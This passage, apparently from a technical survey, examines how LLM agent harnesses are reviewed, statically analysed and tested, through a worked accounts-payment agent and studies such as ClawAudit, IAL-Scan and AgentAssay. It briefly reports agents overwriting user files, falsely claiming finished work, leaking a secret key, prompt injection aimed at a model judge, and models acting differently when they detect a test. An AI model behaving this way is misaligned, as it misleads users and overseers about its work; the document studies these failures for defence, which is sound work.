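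A limit in code can contain the failure. OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation gives a default nesting depth of one, so the main agent can start sub-agents but they cannot start more. OpenAI warns that a higher limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new agents, which use time and tokens. The limit works whatever the model requests, but it doesn't make the sub-agent do its assigned job, and it also blocks useful nested delegation. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, instead uses written instructions that forbid sub-agents to delegate unless the user asks. Like the message in issue 13491, these instructions depend on the model following them. They also tell the main agent to copy none of its conversation to sub-agents by default, which removes the source of the confusion but also any background the sub-agent needed.

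### Whether to fix the harness or the model

Users mostly want developers to change the harness. In 168 of the 255 reports, Chen and colleagues found that a user had either complained about the harness or written a code change for it. Developers merged a harness change in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In 116 cases they responded without settling where a fix belonged, and in 38 they did not respond. Users and developers directly disagreed in only 19 cases, where users asked for a harness change and developers blamed the model. Users wrote their own fix for 114 issues, and developers merged 43 of these fixes.

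In Codex issue 5807, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user proposed that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit from the model. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this, and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." The proposal is attractive because a program can determine whether a file has changed since the agent last read it. But a check on the editing tool would miss a file that the model overwrites through the shell.

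In Codex issue 10828, the agent wrote that it was continuing and would return when the work was complete, but its turn had already ended. A user wanted the program to give notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly. The developer saw little to do except train the model better. A harness that ends a run at the first reply without a tool call cannot easily tell an early stop from a finished job, because it would have to determine whether the task was complete. For many tasks, that is as hard to check as Q.

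A harness fix takes effect from the next release, applies to every model that runs in the harness, and can be reviewed and tested. But it covers only the behaviour that its programmer anticipated, and each new guard adds code to maintain and may block legitimate actions. Some of the merged harness changes only reworded a prompt, so they offer less certainty than the term "harness fix" suggests. Developers can't yet hand much of the work to coding agents. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which agents repaired at most 4.67% of harness bugs, against 40.67% of general software bugs. Agents have improved since then, but Cheng and colleagues still report limited success on 200 newly collected harness bugs.

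Training the model could reduce a class of failures, including ones that no programmer has thought of, without adding code to the harness. However, users have to wait for the new model, and training lowers the failure rate without guaranteeing that the failures won't occur. Only the company that trains the model can do it, so it is a poor option for framework developers, whose users choose among many models. LangChain and CrewAI account for 39 of the 49 bugs in which a reply broke the expected format. Chen and colleagues suggest that Codex and Gemini CLI have fewer of these bugs because their makers design the harness and models together.

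OpenAI has sometimes responded to a defect by changing both the model and the harness. Its 2025 investigation found that when Codex failed to apply an edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and recreated it. An interruption between those two steps could leave the user without the file. OpenAI planned to train future models not to do this and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits in the harness.

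## Code review and static analysis of agent code

Reading the code would not have revealed some of the faults in the previous section, because they depended on a particular reply from the model. Faults such as a missing check, an undocumented side effect or a loop without a limit are in the source whatever the model replies, so reviewers and analysers can look for them before anyone runs the agent. The main difficulty for both is the model call, where data and control pass through a component that has no source code to read.

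### Taint analysis with a model in the path

Taint analysis checks whether untrusted data can reach an operation where it could do harm. The analyst lists the sources (places where untrusted data enters), the sinks (sensitive operations) and the sanitisers (checks or conversions that make the data safe). The analyser marks every value from a source as tainted, along with any value computed from it. It then reports each path on which a tainted value reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser.

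The method works well on a version of the accounts program with no model in it:

```
text = read_invoice(invoice_id)
account = find_account_number(text)
pay_supplier(account, amount)
```

The invoice text is a source because an outsider wrote it, and the account argument of `pay_supplier` is a sink. The analyser follows the mark from `text` to `account` and reports the third line. If the programmer makes the payment conditional on `account in REGISTER`, the analyser no longer reports that line.

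The analyser can't follow the data through the agent's twelve-line loop in two places. First, the invoice text enters the message list, which the next pass sends to `model`, and the analyser can't determine which parts of the reply derive from the invoice. Second, the payment appears in the source only as `TOOLS[call.name](**call.arguments)`. Analysers rely on a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, and this line doesn't name the function it calls. If the analyser skips the line, it treats `pay_supplier` as a function that nothing calls and reports no danger.

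The usual fix is to treat every model reply as untrusted and add a call graph edge from the dispatch line to every registered tool. The analyser can then trace the path from invoice to payment for any reply the model could return. But once the agent has read an invoice, the harness resends that text on every pass, so every later reply is marked untrusted, including replies that do exactly what the user wanted. The number of reports also grows quickly. An agent with ten tools that return outside text and ten that change something has a hundred pairs of source and sink, and the analyser has no basis for dropping any of them.

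For the accounts agent, the repaired analysis would report three flows:

- The account number reaches `pay_supplier`. This is a false alarm, because the gate checks the account against the register. But the check is in a separate function that returns only true or false, and many analysers would fail to connect it with the argument.
- The amount reaches `pay_supplier`. This is a real flaw, because the gate ignores the amount.
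- The invoice identifier goes back into `read_invoice`. This is harmless if the tool only looks up invoices by number, but serious if it accepts any file path, so someone has to read the tool's code.

### ClawAudit and the cost of triage

When almost every value in the loop is tainted, analysts learn more by looking for sensitive operations that lack a check. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can use its shell, files, browser and stored credentials. They used the popular analysers Semgrep, which matches patterns against the syntax of the source, and CodeQL, which turns the program into a database and queries it.

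ClawAudit is a set of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries based on OpenClaw's security advisories, the notices a project publishes about its own flaws. Of 602 advisories published between January and May 2026, 446 had a fix from which the vulnerable code could be recovered. The 229 from before 1 April served as the basis for the rules and queries. One query flags a function that builds a file path from a variable with a name like `userpath` and doesn't check where the path leads. The finished set was then run once on the code from the 217 later advisories.

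| Rules | Later advisories detected by Semgrep | Later advisories detected by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules only | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 30 of 217 (13.8%) |
| Standard rules plus ClawAudit | 145 of 217 (66.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

Detection rates on the earlier and later advisories differed by less than four points, so the rules were not simply fitted to old flaws. Detection improved most for flaws with a recognisable form. Across all 446 advisories, standard Semgrep found none of the 15 cases in which the agent could follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) somewhere it shouldn't, while Semgrep with ClawAudit found 13. CodeQL did better than Semgrep on authorisation bypasses, at 81% against 58%, because it can recognise a check in a helper function.

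These detection rates are generous because a rule received credit if it fired anywhere in a file that the fix later changed, even on an unrelated line. The benchmark also contained no harmless code on which to count false alarms, so Zhang, Li and colleagues scanned the complete OpenClaw source code as of June 2026. Semgrep produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL 3,756. One person read 25 findings from each tool, and only 3 in each sample matched the flaw that the rule described. With 6 matches in 50 findings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. At five minutes per finding, one reviewer would need about 290 hours to check all the Semgrep findings.

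Many of the false alarms occurred because the rules identified untrusted data by variable name, and a variable named `target` may also hold a trusted setting. Others occurred because the rules did not detect checks in another module. All six real hits came from narrow rules, and the rules that fired most often produced none, so a team short of time could start with the narrow ones.

Proper taint tracking would avoid guessing from names, but it can be slow at this scale. On the full OpenClaw source, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, including the one for command injection, failed to finish within four hours each. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the paths between sources and sinks are denser and longer in an agent than in a conventional web server. They propose, but have not built, a taint analysis for agents whose sources would include tool outputs, model-written arguments and stored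 memories.

Static analysis cannot find a flaw that looks the same as correct code, such as a list of forbidden commands with one entry missing. ClawAudit's detection rate for incomplete lists was 37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. Likewise, an analyser can confirm that the gate checks the supplier register, but not that every account on it belongs to a real supplier.

### Starting from the tool

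Analysts can also avoid tracing data through the model call by starting the trace inside each tool. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which analyzes agents written in Python, treats every parameter of a tool function as untrusted, since the model may supply any value, and checks whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as executing code or querying a database. It also searches for exposed credentials and reads configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

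On 22 samples with 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a security scanner for Python, found 11, although Bandit's hits and misses add up to only 37. The sample is small, and the tool's developers also assembled the benchmark. Ten of the flaws were in MCP configurations and 12 were exposed credentials, and Semgrep caught only one of these 22. Much of Agent Audit's advantage therefore came from checking places that general scanners neglect, and it isn't clear how much came from better code analysis.

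Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score to limit false alarms, but this can hide real flaws. A flow inside a tool function starts at 0.90. A recognised sanitiser multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers it to 0.18, below the 0.30 needed for the finding to appear. A type check counts as a recognised sanitiser, but an account number can pass one and still belong to an attacker. The tool also follows data only within a single function, so it could not detect that the firm's gate had already checked the account before `pay_supplier` ran.

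### Loops without a limit

The accounts agent has another flaw that a reader can find without knowing anything about the model. Its loop begins with `while True` and ends only when a reply contains no tool calls. If the model keeps requesting tools, the run continues, and each pass costs more than the last because the message list keeps growing. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this an infinite agentic loop, and they wrote an analyser, IAL-Scan, to find such loops:

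1. The analyser translates the source into a common form that records model calls, tool calls, changes to stored state, and limits.
2. It adds the connections that a framework makes on the developer's behalf. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer declares that control returns from a tool to the model, and no line of the developer's own code makes that call.
3. It searches the resulting graph for cycles that contain a costly call or a growing store of data.
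4. It checks whether a fixed limit covers each cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count, and neither does a limit on an inner agent that an outer loop can restart.

The accounts agent would fail the last check, and replacing `while True` with `for step in range(50)` would fix it.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories, and its static steps produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 screened these down to 74, and two researchers read the code and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. They confirmed each loop by finding no effective limit in the code, not by watching an agent run without end. Without the framework connections, the analyser raised 276 alerts but found only 61 of the 68 loops. At least five of the six false alarms in the full run involved limits set outside the loop, such as a framework's default or a counter elsewhere in the program.

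### What a tool does besides its stated job

The gate and the proof of P do not cover what happens inside `pay_supplier`. A model chooses tools by their descriptions, which can be incomplete. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file, as described, but also logs the file's size to a metrics service. The paper's system works out a tool's effects from its code. Analysts first label common library functions with their effects, such as writing a file or contacting the network. A static analysis then finds every labelled function the tool can reach and compiles a short summary of the tool's effects. The agent's harness checks this summary against the user's policy before each call.

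A summary of this kind can enforce a rule such as "no network access", but not "write only to the project folder", because the model supplies the path only when it calls the tool. Static analysis alone would have to reject every tool that writes to a path the model chooses. Adam and colleagues therefore require tool developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that receives its limits with each call. A second analysis checks that the developer has wrapped every effect and passed the limits on unchanged. They report that the prototype found unprotected effects in a real third-party tool server, but one server is only preliminary evidence.

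Lists of effects also expose dangerous combinations of tools. Adam and colleagues observed an agent using Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file containing a secret key into a new project and later publish the project on GitHub. Each tool worked as described, but an analyst could have predicted the danger because one tool could bring private data into the project and another could publish it. The accounts agent would have a similar pair if the firm added a `send_email` tool alongside `read_invoice`. Banning all such pairs would also ban much of what people want agents to do, and the source code doesn't show which emails the model will write.

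### How a reviewer finds the relevant code

Human reviewers have to find the code behind a behaviour before they can judge it. In the accounts agent, one function decides on payments, but in a harness of a million lines, the code for a single behaviour may be spread over many files and linked only through shared data. *Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating a guide organised by what the harness does. A static analysis extracts the functions and the calls between them, and logs any call it can't resolve instead of guessing the target. A language model then groups the code by stage of execution and describes it at three levels, from the whole system down to single functions or files with links to the source. When the code changes, the system updates the affected entries.

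Wang and colleagues tested the guide with 30 change requests for Codex and 30 for Terminus-2, another open-source harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned each change with and without the guide, and three models scored the plans. On Codex, the plans made with the guide won 38% of comparisons and lost 28%. On Terminus-2, they won 46% and lost 27%. The rest were ties. The planner also used fewer tokens with the guide, 13% fewer on Codex and 9% fewer on Terminus-2.

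The evidence that the planner found more of the relevant code is weaker. The share of relevant Codex files it found rose from 55% to 70% when a plan by Claude Opus 4.8 was the answer key, but stayed between 49% and 50% when the key was a plan by GPT-5.5. Both keys may be incomplete, and no human reviewers took part. Even 70% would be too low for an audit of complete mediation, which fails if a single route to the bank bypasses the gate.

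### Language models as reviewers

How well a language model reviews code depends on the model and the material it receives. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) used an agent, run on three open models, to scan Python projects and concluded that it was not yet a suitable replacement for a conventional scanner. They hosted the models on a gaming laptop with 12 GB of graphics memory, so the result doesn't extend to frontier models. They also used the output of Bandit, a conventional scanner, as the baseline, so the comparison reveals little about flaws that Bandit misses.

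Hou and colleagues gave Codex, running the stronger model GPT-5.5, three minutes on each of the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had found a candidate. Codex raised 140 alerts and found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops, although it ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects. GPT-5.5 without an agent, reading files one at a time, found 23. The comparison favours IAL-Scan, because the 68 loops were its own findings. The researchers reviewed the other alerts from Codex and GPT-5.5 and confirmed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed.

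GPT-5.5 did better as a filter for the static analyser's candidates. It cut the number a reviewer would have to read from 340 to 74, and the false alarms among them from 272 to 6, by Hou and colleagues' count. They describe manual review of the 74 remaining candidates but not of those the model dismissed, so the true number of false alarms may be lower than 272. The filter was also unstable, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same 340 candidates. Three other models kept between 41 and 54. A filter like this saves reviewers a great deal of time, but a clean result from it is weak evidence that an agent has no unbounded loops.

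### Allowed actions and actual choices

Suppose the firm corrects every fault described so far. The gate checks the amount as well as the account, the loop stops after 50 passes, and `pay_supplier` contacts only the bank. A good analyser could then establish that the agent can only read invoices and pay registered suppliers no more than they billed, but it could not predict which invoices the agent would pay. If the firm switched to a different model, the analyser's output would not change, even if the new model began paying bills that the old one had held back.

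The model's choices also affect how much a static finding matters, since a flawed tool does harm only if the model calls it with harmful arguments. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore run the agent to check each suspected flaw. On LangFlow, a platform for building agents, their tool confirmed 11 flaws, while AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that also runs the agent, found 3. They report no validated flaws there for Agent Audit, which reads only the code. They explain that a static analyser can't tell whether the model will ever try to call the vulnerable tool, or whether another safeguard would block the call. Failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove the code is safe, because a different model might call the tool in a way the first one never did. A missing check is therefore worth fixing even if no run has reached it.

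## Testing software built around a stochastic model call

Testing shows what an agent does on the runs somebody tries, whereas static analysis lists the actions it could take. Because the same request can lead to different runs, developers test in layers, starting with parts that involve no model and ending with complete runs of the real agent. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) adapts the "test automation pyramid" from ordinary software. The pyramid has many quick tests of single functions at the bottom, fewer tests of how the functions interact in the middle, and a few tests of the whole system at the top.

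### Unit tests and mocked replies

The accounts agent's gate is an ordinary function, so a unit test, which checks one small piece of code, can call it directly. But a gate that passes every unit test gives no protection if the loop never calls it. To test the loop cheaply, developers replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns replies prepared in advance:

```
def test_refuses_unregistered_account():
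    model = MockModel([
        tool_call("pay_supplier", account="999", amount=100),
        text("All invoices paid."),
    ])
    run_agent("Pay the July invoices.", model, bank)
    assert bank.payments == []
```

The `bank` here is also a stand-in that only records payments. The test takes milliseconds, uses no tokens and gives the same result every time. It fails if anyone removes the gate from the loop. It passes even though the mocked run ends with a false claim, because it checks only the payments.

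Developers can write the replies by hand or record them from a real run and replay them. Recorded replies are more realistic, but they don't change when a developer rewrites the system prompt, so the test can't detect how the new wording affects the model. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Donheiser, 2026) describes a hypothetical update that passes every unit test but makes the agent run a web search whenever a user says hello.

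A mocked model tests the code only against replies that someone thought of or recorded, and the agent-reactive bugs that Chen and colleagues collected often came from replies the programmer had not planned for. Property-based testing covers more replies by generating many of them automatically and checking that a condition, such as P, holds after each one. Since no model is involved, a computer could quickly run the accounts agent through all 1,024 sequences of ten calls to its two tools, with random accounts and malformed amounts mixed in. The generator still produces only the kinds of reply its author described, and the results don't show how often the real model would produce each one.

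### How much of the harness developers test

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how much model-dependent code developers' own tests run in ten popular open-source agents. They counted a line of the harness as model-dependent if it uses a model's output or if that output determines whether the line runs. These lines averaged 22% of the code, and the existing tests ran 44% of them.

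Running a line of code tests little unless the test also checks the result, so Xiong and colleagues also used mutation testing. A tool plants small faults in the code one at a time, and the mutation score is the share of faults that make some test fail. The average score for the model-dependent code was 33.6%. In the accounts agent, a planted fault might change `in REGISTER` to `not in REGISTER`. The mocked test above would catch it, but a test that checked only whether the agent finished would run the same line and miss it.

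Individual projects vary widely around these averages. Tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent, ran 93% of the model-dependent lines and caught 71% of the planted faults. For RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, the figures were 5% and 4%. Xiong and colleagues credit Kimi Code's result to reusable helpers that build valid fake replies and play them back in a valid order. OpenClaw also has many mocks, but its developers must assemble the setup again for each path, and its tests caught 53% of the faults. This explanation comes from comparing two projects, so it is only suggestive.

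Tests covered policy guards, which check permissions, more thoroughly than most of this code. In a sample of 700 branch conditions, tests exercised every outcome for 15 of the 30 guards, but for only 18% of the conditions that handle error recovery and 14% of those that coordinate agents. A tester can check a guard with one allowed call and one forbidden call, while testing error recovery requires a run that has already gone wrong in a particular way and has a consistent history.

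Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, in which a language model writes tests for the untested lines, using prompts that describe the data formats and order of events the harness expects. It found 122 bugs in the current versions of the agents, of which 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper was submitted. It missed most of a set of 250 historical bugs, catching 43, but the best general-purpose test generator caught only 2.

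### Assertions and contracts over traces

A trace is the recorded sequence of model replies, tool calls and results in a run. Kohl and colleagues record each operation in a standard format and write assertions about the trace. The agent can run with either a mocked or a real model. For the accounts agent, an assertion could require the agent to read each invoice before paying it, or never to pay an invoice twice. When an assertion fails, the developer knows which step to look at.

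Trace assertions can be too strict. A test that expects the agent to read one invoice, pay it and then read the next would reject a run that read all ten before paying any, although either order would serve the user equally well. Traces also contain only what the harness records. If the agent pays through a shell, the trace holds a shell command, so an assertion about `pay_supplier` has nothing to check.

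*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) turns such assertions into contracts, which are conditions that a program can check on a single step or on the trace so far, such as "a verification must precede any tool call with side effects within a set number of steps". The checker finds the first step that breaks the contract and saves a record from which developers can replay the run. The framework also introduces faults on purpose. For example, a tester could make the bank's service time out after it has taken a payment and see whether the agent pays again. The paper describes the method but reports no experiments with it.

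One of their contracts detects an agent that is making no progress. It counts the work remaining, such as unresolved subtasks and pending approvals, and raises an alarm if the count does not fall within a set number of steps. If the firm counted unpaid invoices and allowed eight steps, the contract would wrongly flag the run that reads all ten invoices before paying any. A longer window would avoid the false alarm but take longer to catch an agent that was stuck.

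### The oracle problem

A contract is a partial test oracle because it detects violations of one written rule. Deciding whether the whole run was correct is harder because, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, the same request can have many acceptable answers, and acceptability may depend on who is asking. Developers use several substitutes for a full oracle alongside contracts.

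Final-state checks compare the state after a run with an expected state. They accept any order of steps, but they miss actions that don't change the state being compared. An accounts agent that emailed the supplier register to an outsider and then paid the right bills would pass. To write down the expected state, the test's author also has to decide what "the July invoices" means, which transfers Q from the user to the author.

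The check is also software and can have bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one while using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with tools serves a simulated customer. To grade a run, τ-bench resets the database, runs a reference solution on it and compares the result with the state the agent left, but it never restores the agent's state. This does not affect the benchmark's own runner, which uses the verdict and does not read the database again. Chen's harness read the database after each session, so it was grading the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

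The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the recorded tool calls against a clean database. Rates for individual agents fell by 24 to 34 points, enough to change which agent ranked first. Checks with known answers can expose such faults. A run that accomplishes nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and grading must leave the database unchanged. Chen's checks caught 54 of 57 distinguishable planted faults, but the method did not carry over to a second benchmark.

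Metamorphic relations let a tester check an agent without knowing the correct answer, by comparing two runs. If the tester shuffles the invoices in the folder, for example, the agent should still pay the same set. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines four families of such relations for agents, including reordering the input and making small changes to it. An agent that wrongly pays a disputed bill in both orders still satisfies the relation. Two runs can also differ by chance on identical input, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of a bug.

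Developers can also have a language model grade the run. A model judge can handle free text and vague criteria that no other oracle can, but Chen cites studies in which scores varied with the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. A judge that reads only the agent's final message cannot detect a confident false claim about finished work. Giving it the full trace helps, but the trace includes the invoice text, which could carry a prompt injection aimed at the judge.

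### How many runs are enough

Even with a perfect oracle, one successful run is only weak evidence that the next will succeed. If an agent fails a proportion *p* of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* clean runs is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*. At that confidence level, twenty clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%. To show that an agent fails less than 0.1% of the time, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Testing alone can't provide enough evidence for systems that are allowed to fail only once in many millions of hours, so safety-critical industries have separate rules for them.

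Comparing two versions takes more runs than most people expect. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number of runs per version is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time:

| Success rate of the new version | Runs needed for each version |
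|---|---|
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 680 |
| 88% | about 3,800 |
| 89% | about 14,700 |

An unreliable oracle increases the number of runs needed. If a model judge accepts 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, true success rates of 90% and 85% appear as 87.5% and 83.75%. The gap shrinks by a quarter, so the team needs about 1,370 runs per version instead of 680. If the judge misses one failure in five, showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,750 clean runs.

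Users often care whether an agent succeeds every time, rather than how often it succeeds on average. The chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, often written pass^k, is *p*ᵏ if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of eight successes in a row. When tasks differ in difficulty, the average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest also averages 90%, but its expected pass^8 is 58%. Testers can distinguish these two agents by repeating each task.

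### Stopping early

Running a real agent hundreds of times can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs. At \$5 to \$15 a run, one check would cost \$25,000 to \$75,000, though his own experiments cost only \$227 for 7,605 runs. The figure of 100 fits a comparison against a baseline already known to be 90%. If the team also has to measure the baseline, the same error rates require about 215 runs for each version.

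Bhardwaj's testing framework, AgentAssay, adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the framework's 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends from about 70% to 97%. A required rate of 85% falls inside that interval, so the verdict should be inconclusive.

The framework also uses sequential testing, in which the team checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is strong enough. The method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Here is how it works for an old success rate of 90%, a feared drop to 80%, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed regression:

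1. Start a score at zero.
2. After each failure, add 0.69. A failure is twice as likely at 80% success as at 90%, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.
3. After each success, subtract 0.12, because a success is slightly less likely at 80% than at 90%.
4. If the score reaches 2.89, stop and report a regression. If it falls to −2.25, stop and accept the new version. These limits follow from the two error rates.

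An agent that never fails passes after 20 runs, and each failure adds about six to the number of successes an agent needs to pass. If the true success rate is either 80% or 90%, the test takes about 55 runs on average, roughly half as many as a test with a fixed number of runs. Bhardwaj mentions a saving of about 50% in one place and reports 78% in his experiments. The higher figure is plausible for agents whose success rates are well above 90% or well below 80%, because their tests end quickly.

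AgentAssay saves further runs by using more of each trace than a pass or fail result. It condenses each trace into a short list of numbers, a "fingerprint" of the agent's behaviour, and compares these fingerprints statistically. Bhardwaj reports that this detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass rates detected none. However, a change in behaviour may be harmless or even an improvement, so someone still has to judge it. The framework can also run some checks on old traces without using any tokens, but those traces come from the old version of the agent, so they can't show how a new prompt will affect the model.

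### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Teams that can't afford repeated runs may ship regressions without noticing. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a command-line coding agent, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model each time. Token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in solved tasks, the result that Liu and Han cite.

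Some early releases solved more of the tasks than later ones. Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.44) but also used more tokens. Declines most often followed changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages its context. Zhang and colleagues found the most bugs in a similar layer of agent frameworks.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that every regression they documented had passed the project's automated checks. They conclude that ordinary unit and integration tests can't catch this kind of decline. The conclusion is reasonable for tests that mock the model, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the study looked at published releases, and developers would normally have fixed any regression the checks caught before they published a release. The finding shows that the checks miss some regressions, but it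 doesn't show what share they miss.

A sample of 50 tasks can reveal only large differences in success rate. If two releases each attempt every task once, and the comparison treats the runs as independent, it will reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. Comparing the releases task by task is more sensitive and, judging by the variation between identical reruns that Liu and Han measured, might detect gaps of 15 to 20 points. Comparing each release with the one before requires 34 comparisons, so at the usual 5% level one or two would appear significant by chance. A steady climb over all 35 releases would be easier to detect, since a trend uses every run, but a total gain of a few points could still go undetected. Memorised tasks and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified would shrink the measurable gain further.

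Token use is easier to track than success because every run gives a number instead of a yes or no. A project that can't do enough runs to measure success could still run a small set of tasks before each release and set limits on tokens and tool calls. There is also little time for testing. The five harness projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, with a median review time of under four hours for each proposed change.

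### When the bounds stop applying

All these calculations assume that the tested runs are a fair sample of the runs that matter. Suppose the accounts agent always fails on a rare kind of scanned invoice, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the inputs the tests are drawn from. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 test runs include none of these invoices, so the firm would probably conclude that the agent fails less than 0.1% of the time. If a new supplier then sends such invoices and they become 5% of the workload, the agent will fail at least 5% of the time. Repeating the same few invoices makes the problem worse, because 3,000 runs on one invoice bound the failure rate only for that invoice.

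Random testing can't support a claim about security the way it supports a claim about reliability. An attacker who has found the kind of invoice that misleads the model will send it every time, no matter how rare it was in testing. P avoids this weakness because the gate refuses unregistered accounts however unusual the input is.

The agent may also behave differently under test because test environments can contain clues that they aren't real, such as a supplier called "Example Ltd" or a bank that accepts any payment. If the model responds to these clues by being more careful, every test run will share the bias, and more runs will only narrow the estimate around the wrong number. Making tests more realistic reduces the difference in behavior, but a set of results with no failures can't show that the difference is gone.

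A bound also stops applying when any part of the agent changes. Bhardwaj gives the example of a support agent whose routing accuracy falls from 93% to 71% within days because the provider updated the model without notice. Teams can sometimes prevent this by pinning the model version. Otherwise they have to keep testing after release, even if their own code stays the same.

### What open-source projects test

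Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined the repositories of 157 open-source agent projects:

| Kind of test or evaluation | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-style tests | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

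The counts show that such tests exist but don't measure their quality. The study also covers only what is visible in a repository, so it would miss any tests a company keeps private. Even so, the shortage of adversarial tests is striking. The researchers identified 45 projects in which outside text could influence a later action, and 44 of them (97.8%) had none.

The *Tangent* study by Pan and colleagues, which Huo and colleagues cite, found a similar gap by counting tests instead of projects. Only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects checked requirements other than correct function, such as security, performance or privacy. Most of those tested security, and few checked how the agent handles failures such as a tool timing out. Huo and colleagues add that developers have no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. Code coverage doesn't capture which tools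 the agent chooses or the paths its runs take, so teams rely on their own judgement.

Dai and colleagues recommend that every powerful action have a test that fails if somebody removes the control protecting it. This is mutation testing applied to safeguards. The accounts firm could do it in a minute by deleting the call to `gate` and running its tests. If every test still passes, none of them checks that the loop enforces P.

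## Tool descriptions and prompts as specifications

The system prompt is part of an agent's program. So are tool names and descriptions, the notes on each argument, and project instruction files such as AGENTS.md, in which a software team records its conventions for coding agents. The harness sends all of this text to the model, and it influences the agent's actions. Yet tests with a mocked model usually still pass if a programmer rewrites a sentence in the system prompt.

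### One tool definition, from source file to model

Suppose the firm moves `pay_supplier` to a server that other agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In Python, the tool might look like this:

```
@mcp.tool()
def pay_supplier(account: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Pay a supplier. The amount is in euros and includes VAT.
    Use only for invoices the user has asked to pay."""
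    return bank.transfer(account, amount)
```

The definition reaches the model, and comes back as a call, in four steps:

1. The MCP library on the server builds a definition from the function. It copies the function's name, takes the description from the text in triple quotes, and turns the types into an argument schema.
2. The harness connects to the server, requests its list of tools and receives the definition.
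3. The harness adds the definition to its requests to the model. The body of the function stays on the server.
4. The model replies with a tool call. Code in the harness or the server checks the arguments against the schema, and the server runs the function.

The model receives every part of the definition, but code uses only some of them:

| Part of the definition | Use in code |
|---|---|
| Name | Finds the function to run |
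| Types of the arguments | Rejects a call with text in place of a number |
| List of required arguments | Rejects a call that leaves one out |
| "in euros and includes VAT" | None |
| "only for invoices the user has asked to pay" | None |

Now suppose a colleague changes "includes VAT" to "excludes VAT" and leaves the function alone. The type checker, the unit tests and the proof of P give the same results. But on an invoice for €1,000 plus 20% VAT, the model would probably send 1,000 instead of 1,200, and the supplier would be underpaid by €200.

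### The effect of wording, measured

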